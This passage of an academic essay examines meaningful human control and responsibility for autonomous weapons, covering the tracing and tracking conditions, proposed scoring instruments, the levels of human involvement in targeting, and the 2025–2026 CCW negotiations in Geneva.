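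The second requirement can fail even when the law is clear. Several writers have argued that people who depend on computers for their decisions come to feel less responsible for the results. A strict legal duty does not help if a commander lacks the training and experience to see the weapon's actions as her own.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to prevent harm as well as to identify the right person to blame. It should do so by ensuring that there are always people in the chain who are able and motivated to step in beforehand. Engineers who design a car's cruise control, for example, should find out when drivers are actually able and willing to do their part, rather than assume that they will. Training and licensing then become part of the design. Blaming a general who never had a chance to understand her weapon would be unfair and would not make later strikes safer.

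### Vargas and the problem of foresight

Tracing works well for drunk drivers because everybody knows that alcohol impairs driving. But Vargas (2005) argues in *The Trouble with Tracing* that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could reasonably have foreseen it at some suitable earlier time, and that in many cases that seem to call for tracing, they couldn't. He concludes that we must give up tracing, refine this knowledge requirement, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

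One of Vargas's examples is Jeff, a manager who lays off long-standing employees rudely and insensitively. Vargas supposes that Jeff can no longer help being a jerk. He made himself one at 15 because jerks seemed to have more success with girls, and he could not have foreseen then that he would one day lay people off. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that, for Jeff to be responsible, it is enough that he could have foreseen that his new character would lead him to treat some people badly at some point, just as someone who gets drunk need not know exactly what he will do later.

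Learning systems raise the same problem, though Fischer and Tognazzini do not discuss machines. Suppose a commander launches a weapon that has kept learning since its last test, and it attacks a convoy of ambulances because of a pattern nobody knew it had learned. She could not have foreseen this particular attack, but she could have foreseen that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong people. On Fischer and Tognazzini's view, that might be enough to make her responsible.

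I doubt foreseeing mistakes is enough for blame. Every careful driver can foresee that she may one day hurt someone, and we don't blame her for every accident. The drunk driver's earlier choice was already bad, whereas a commander who launches a well-tested weapon with a small, known error rate may have made a defensible choice. Foreseeing some mistakes means she has to justify the launch, but it doesn't make her culpable for each one.

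The tracing condition has the same difficulty, because it requires someone to understand the possible effects of using the system but doesn't specify in how much detail. A sensible standard would require more than a vague awareness that machines make mistakes, which almost anyone has, but less than foreseeing each particular mistake, which nobody could do for a learning system. For example, the person might have to know which kinds of error the weapon makes, how often, and in what conditions. This knowledge goes out of date whenever the weapon learns something new, so an army would have to stop the learning between tests or test again after each change.

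We may also be able to do without tracing. According to Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing*, the philosopher Matt King thinks that recklessness or negligence fully explains our judgements in such cases. The driver's recklessness in getting drunk is enough to explain his responsibility. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that she can't predict its behaviour would likewise be reckless at that moment, however surprising the result. This seems right for her, but it doesn't cover a commander who took every reasonable care.

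### Crootof on criminal liability and war torts

Crootof has this careful commander in mind when she rejects Human Rights Watch's suggestion that meaningful human control could solve the accountability problem. She imagines an operator with sufficient information and training who makes an informed decision to deploy a well-tested and largely predictable weapon. The weapon then does something unexpected that amounts to a serious violation of the law of war. We can identify who was supposed to be in control. But nobody acted wilfully, and Crootof holds that without wilful action nobody is liable under international criminal law, whether commander, programmer or manufacturer.

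She proposes instead to make states liable for "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. This liability would compensate victims, improve the formal ways of recognising a state's fault, and deter serious violations. Part of the legal basis may already exist. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, point out that under existing rules on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's own organs counts as the state's conduct, whether a human or a machine carried out the act.

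The 2018 account can accept most of this, because it is about moral responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, whereas some forms of tort liability require only fairly simple causal control. Crootof's operator appears to satisfy the tracing condition, provided she also realises that she will have to answer for the weapon. She could still be morally responsible even though a court could not convict her.

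It is less clear what she is morally responsible *for*. If she took proper care, she owes people an explanation of why she used the weapon, but it is hard to see what she did wrong. Sparrow thought that a war can be just only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths. She meets that requirement if being responsible means having to answer for them. If it means deserving blame or punishment, satisfying the tracing condition is not enough, and neither is state liability. War torts could still support tracing indirectly, since a government that has to pay for its weapons' mistakes has a financial reason to train its commanders.

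### Making the condition checkable

An inspector who wanted to apply the tracing condition would need to know what to look for. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that a system of people and machines should have:

1. **An explicit moral domain.** Designers state where the system *ought* to operate as well as where it can, and the machine stays within those limits.
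2. **Compatible representations.** People and machine have matching pictures of the task and of each other's limits. A driver who thinks the car is in control, while the car's software treats the driver as in control, is in danger.
3. **Ability and authority.** Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A general who is legally responsible for a weapon she can't assess fails this test.
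4. **Explicit links.** Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system is aware of her responsibility at the time, and for any outcome, others can readily identify the human decisions that led to it.

The fourth property is stricter than the original condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. The 2018 wording requires that a person with the right understanding be involved, but not that anyone be able to find the decision behind a particular strike. They want designers and users to log all relevant decisions so that it can be found. They consider the four properties necessary but not sufficient, even together. The properties come in degrees, and the proposal includes no scale for measuring them. Its two examples are automated cars and software for screening job applicants.

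Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to score tracing itself, also for cars. It rates four aspects from 0 to 5: whether anyone exerts operational control, whether a human is involved, how well people understand the system, and how well they understand their own moral responsibility. Each aspect receives the highest score that any person achieves on it, and the final result is the lowest of the four. An automated car that a human could also drive scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, so its final result was 2.

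This procedure has a flaw that matters for weapons, because it lets different people supply the two kinds of understanding. The following scores are invented to represent the split-knowledge case:

| | Understands the system | Understands own responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Commander | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Highest score | 5 | 5 | 1 |

If the first two aspects also score 5, the weapon gets the maximum score, although it fails under the 2018 account. The procedure should take each person's lower score and then use the highest of these, which is 1.

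Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) maps who and what can influence a system instead of giving it a score. The machine, its user and any remote supervisor are at the centre. Around them are the designers, those who train the users, and the operating environment, with regulators and society further out. For each group, an analyst asks what control it can exert and how it could improve the system or its users, for example through software updates or training. This helps to identify who might satisfy the tracing condition, but does not establish that anyone does. Calvert's worked example is medical diagnosis, and he says that progress in defence has stalled.

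Nayak and colleagues do score actual weapons, though only in cyberspace. Their instrument rates how well a state understands a system (U), can predict its actions (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit it afterwards (A), each from 0 to 1. The total is

0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A.

Stuxnet, the program that attacked Iranian centrifuges, scores 0.60, 0.55, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.30 on the five criteria, for a weighted total of 0.44. The pass mark rises with the probability that a target is civilian, and is 0.875 when that probability is 85 per cent. Eleven operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states score between 0.19 and 0.66, so all of them fail. A hypothetical defensive system with a kill switch and regular legislative review passes with 0.91, but three runs of a language model using the same criteria gave it only 0.80 to 0.82.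 Nayak and colleagues call their weights illustrative and have not yet convened the panel of human experts they recommend.

They present the audit score as their measure of traceability. The score depends on whether a log of each action survives and whether an outside body can review that log, which resembles the backward half of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' fourth property. The instrument scores understanding separately, but it does not measure whether anyone realised that they would be held to account.

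The scores also come from public reports, and where these lack information, a system gets the lowest mark. This biases the results towards Nayak and colleagues' negative finding, not against it as they say, because lower scores make an operation more likely to fail. The problem is serious for secret operations. The officers behind Stuxnet may have understood it thoroughly and known exactly who would answer for it, but public reports would probably not show this.

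## Whether a human must approve each target

Many campaigners want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell demanded such "near-time lethal decisions" in the subtitle of her chapter *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014). The philosopher Peter Asaro had already argued for a ban in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report their view, nobody has meaningful control over an autonomous weapon unless an operator makes such a decision before every attack.

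Roorda (2016) disagrees in *NATO's Targeting Process*. He thinks commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they launch the weapon. Commanders who follow it will use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend. Using it elsewhere would be a conscious and culpable decision for which they are responsible.

This argument leaves out the commander who follows the procedure in good faith but misunderstands the weapon. If the weapon then does something she did not intend, no one can trace the result to a culpable decision she made.

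### The verdict of the 2018 account

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree in principle with Roorda that a person can control an attack without being close to it in space or time, and without being its immediate cause. They also agree that a person's official duties help determine what she controls and answers for.

They reject his assumption that present procedures will be enough for any future weapon. A procedure can require a commander to understand her weapon, but Saxon's questions show how hard that is. Even if she does understand it, she may not see its actions as her own.

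In their view, the robots of 2018 fail the tracking condition, so one that could start attacks without human supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. For example, it might have to distinguish ordinary civilians from civilians who seem to have joined the fighting, which it could not do reliably.

This last judgement concerns unsupervised attacks. It does not require a human to approve each target, since someone can supervise a weapon without doing so. It also depends on what machines can do. The two philosophers leave open that, given technical and institutional progress, highly autonomous future weapons could be under meaningful human control if people use them only for "the right kind of operations". They do not say which operations those are.

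### Varying the human role

A more specific answer comes from an international lawyer and a philosopher of science, Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They think any single rule for all weapons will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Whatever the weapon, human control has to prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, keep someone criminally responsible, and ensure that moral agents make the decisions about people's lives. They distinguish five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

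1. A human selects the targets and starts every attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects targets and a human must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can veto.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals set at the start, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, and states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and settings. Level 4 might be acceptable for systems that only defend against objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. Level 3 might be enough when planners have already chosen the targets and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It might also be enough for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas. A weapon's ability to learn, operate in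 a swarm, or search an area for a long time would count in favour of stricter control.

Amoroso and Tamburrini generally rule out level 5 because commanders can't foresee enough. They use a definition of control from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
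- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon, can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to attack. In that time the enemy might move a radar next to a school, so the commander can't be confident that the situation at the end of the flight will be relevantly similar to the one she had in mind at launch.

Amoroso and Tamburrini make an exception where the limits on space and time are so tight that a human is still clearly choosing the targets. Suppose someone fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that they do not all hit the same tank. No human decides which missile hits which tank, but they count this as level 1. They consider the British Brimstone missile, which in one mode searches a "kill box" for targets, a borderline case, but would not make an exception for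 it because the missile and not the user seems to select the target. Because this autonomous mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, the Royal Air Force had the missile modified after a request in 2007, so that a person could select the target with a laser.

In both missile cases, people do nothing after launch, but the cases differ in how precisely someone specified the targets beforehand. If a precise enough specification can replace approval of each target, Amoroso and Tamburrini's disagreement with Roorda is largely about how precise it has to be.

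In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), Miller argues for prohibiting off-the-loop weapons, which a human cannot veto, but thinks some on-the-loop weapons, which a human can veto, may be morally acceptable under restrictive conditions. This position, too, requires less than human approval of each target. Miller also suggests that collective responsibility may help with the responsibility gap, whereas tracing has to lead to at least one individual.

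A veto is a difficult threshold to rely on, however. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that as weapons get faster, supervision may become a formality. People also tend to trust machines too much, especially when their only task is to override a machine's decisions. A weapon whose manual puts a human on the loop could therefore operate without effective supervision in practice.

### Wood's objections to tracking

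Wood (2026, published online November 2025) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can have meaningful control even over off-the-loop weapons. He considers requiring direct control over individual attacks a disguised ban. Such a requirement would rule out many missile defences, and possibly ordinary munitions that release several warheads at separate targets. He shares the 2018 account's view that control can be exercised in advance, but thinks the account's tracking condition is too demanding.

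Wood's first counterexample is a thermostat. He sets the one in his office to 72°F, and it adjusts the heating as he wants. If a colleague with a medical condition is coming to visit, he has a moral reason to make the room warmer, but the thermostat can't respond to that reason. In another version, the thermostat learns how warm Wood feels and adjusts the room to suit him. He wears a thick sweater on the day of the visit, so the thermostat cools the room and his colleague suffers. Wood thinks the thermostat was under his control throughout, and that he simply forgot what he owed his colleague.

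He also imagines firing a gun blindly into the air. He would not control where the bullets landed, but he would control the gun, and he would be using that control negligently and criminally. He argues that anyone who denies this must also say that people lose control of their weapons whenever the wind affects a bullet. He adds that international law does not require weapons to track reasons, since weapons don't make decisions.

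The thermostat is a problem only if tracking applies to the device alone, but the 2018 account applies it to people and device together. Wood and his thermostat can together respond to the colleague's condition while Wood can change the setting. He supposes that he can change it only early in the morning. If he then first hears about the visit at noon, neither he nor the thermostat can respond. It seems natural to say that he controlled the temperature in the morning but no longer does.

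This suggests how to apply tracking to people and weapons together without letting every weapon pass just because a sane commander uses it. The test should also cover the time between her last decision and the end of the attack. During that time, either the person and the weapon must still be able to respond to morally relevant changes, or someone must have made sure that such changes are unlikely. The 2018 account allows the second option, as with the car in a lane without pedestrians.

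The blind-firing case is a weaker objection to the 2018 account than it looks. Under that account, control requires reasonable reliability, so a small effect of the wind does not remove it, whereas a person firing blindly has no reliable way of hitting or avoiding anything. We can still blame her by tracing the harm to her decision to fire. Wood's own standard also seems to count against him. He later says a system is under meaningful human control if the user knows it well enough to reasonably foresee and limit its results, but the blind shooter can foresee only that she may hit someone.

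Wood is right about the law, but the tracking condition is a moral requirement for designing a system of people and machines.

### The anti-tank weapon and the bulldozers

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Since nobody will supervise it after launch, the people deploying it have to set limits beforehand:

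- **Place.** They keep it away from building sites, and from farmland where heavy vehicles may be working.
- **Time.** They might use it at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be, and program it to switch itself off after an hour.
- **Target type.** They decide what profile an object must match and which sensors must agree. Tanks on soft ground may produce hardly any seismic signal, so requiring one could stop the weapon from attacking anything. They can also add a camera, or a list of markings that the weapon must not attack.

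Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop.

These limits can make the weapon much safer even if it gets no better at recognising bulldozers. As an invented example, suppose it is equally likely to attack any tank or bulldozer in its area. If there are 8 of each during the day, half its attacks will be on bulldozers. If there are still 8 tanks at night but only 0.2 bulldozers on average, about 1 in 41 will be.

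But the result depends on the estimate of 0.2. If the day's fighting has blocked a road and 2 bulldozers come out at night to clear it, 1 attack in 5 will hit a bulldozer. The deployer may have had no way of knowing about the bulldozers at launch, and the weapon can't alert her to them.

Wood accepts that such mistakes will happen. He compares the deployer to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing there is a small chance that civilians are inside. If the grenade kills a civilian, that does not show that the soldier lacked control over it. The comparison works when the deployer has a good estimate of the risk and can justify taking it. It works less well for a weapon that searches for hours, because her estimate becomes outdated. Wood says that precautions will probably have to be more extensive as the distance in space and time grows, and he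 rules out weapons that keep learning in the field. Miller, by contrast, thinks the unpredictability of self-learning weapons need not make their use wrong under some restricted conditions.

The weapon may also correctly identify a tank whose crew is surrendering. Attacking them would be unlawful, but the radar, acoustic and seismic sensors can't detect a surrender, and choosing an area without bulldozers doesn't solve this problem. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a human to approve attacks on people partly so that someone can check whether they are out of the fight. A short time limit makes an attack on a surrendering crew less likely, and an artillery shell can't recognise a surrender either. The case for approval is therefore stronger the longer the weapon searches and the more likely its targets are to surrender, provided that the person approving the attack can see them.

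### Why approval may not be enough

A human may approve every target without properly considering them. Wood explains this by contrasting systems that extend a person's will with systems to which she offloads it. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a certain grid square and launches a weapon that she knows can do this, the weapon extends her will because each strike results from her decision.

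Decision-support software, which analyses intelligence and recommends targets, can weaken human control even though it cannot fire anything and a human may make every final choice. The human sees the recommendation before she forms her own view, and it influences how she interprets the evidence. She may also assume that the software has taken more into account than she could. If she simply defers to it, Wood thinks that approving each strike does not give her meaningful control.

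Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also point out that a person in the loop may be able to influence only the less important parts of a process. For example, an analyst who can reject a recommended target may have no influence over how the software chooses its recommendations.

Wood goes too far when he calls this a difference in kind between decision-support software and autonomous weapons. He says people who deploy an autonomous weapon must consider the whole engagement in advance, but nothing forces them to. They could accept the manufacturer's default settings, or let decision-support software choose the grid square. He also admits that well-designed software and good training can improve people's judgment. Whether a system extends or replaces a person's will seems to depend mainly on how they use it.

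Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a similar problem across many areas of law in *Humans in the Loop*. Policy-makers worried about an algorithm's weaknesses often add a human to the process, expecting each to make up for the other's. The three legal scholars call this a trap, because a human and a machine working together create new problems. They recommend regulating the combined system. For targeting, this would mean looking at how much time, information and training the person has and how many targets she must review, as well as whether she presses the button.

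### The wording in Geneva

By 2025 the Geneva negotiators had replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suggests that some states found the older term too political. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) objects that the older term was too vague, since some people took it to mean a person pulling the trigger and others took it to mean control spread among everyone who develops and deploys a weapon. "Context-appropriate" is similarly vague, because it doesn't specify what kind of control each context requires.

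The human control proposed in the draft does not seem to require approval of each target. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, the draft proposed this control for systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, and a weapon that needs approval for every target would not be such a system. The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), also states that armed forces may use these weapons only in accordance with the law of war, which implies that some uses are lawful. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that the chair moved the phrase describing this control from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons.

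The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. When its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week, he spoke of control and human judgement but did not use the words "context-appropriate", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia said at the same meeting that states should decide for themselves the form of human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Shortly before the report's adoption, Turkey stated for the record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript.

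The chair also explained that the report distinguishes between a specific group of targets that the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the weapon selects. A weapon that selects from a class counts as autonomous. On this reading, the report would cover Wood's anti-tank weapon but probably not missiles fired at a particular line of tanks. The distinction is close to Amoroso and Tamburrini's, but the report uses it only to determine which weapons the rules apply to, not to prohibit them.

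On 21 November 2026 the countries in the Convention agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on these weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules, although seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The Convention works by consensus, so any country could block a requirement to approve each target, and Russia's position in September suggests it would.
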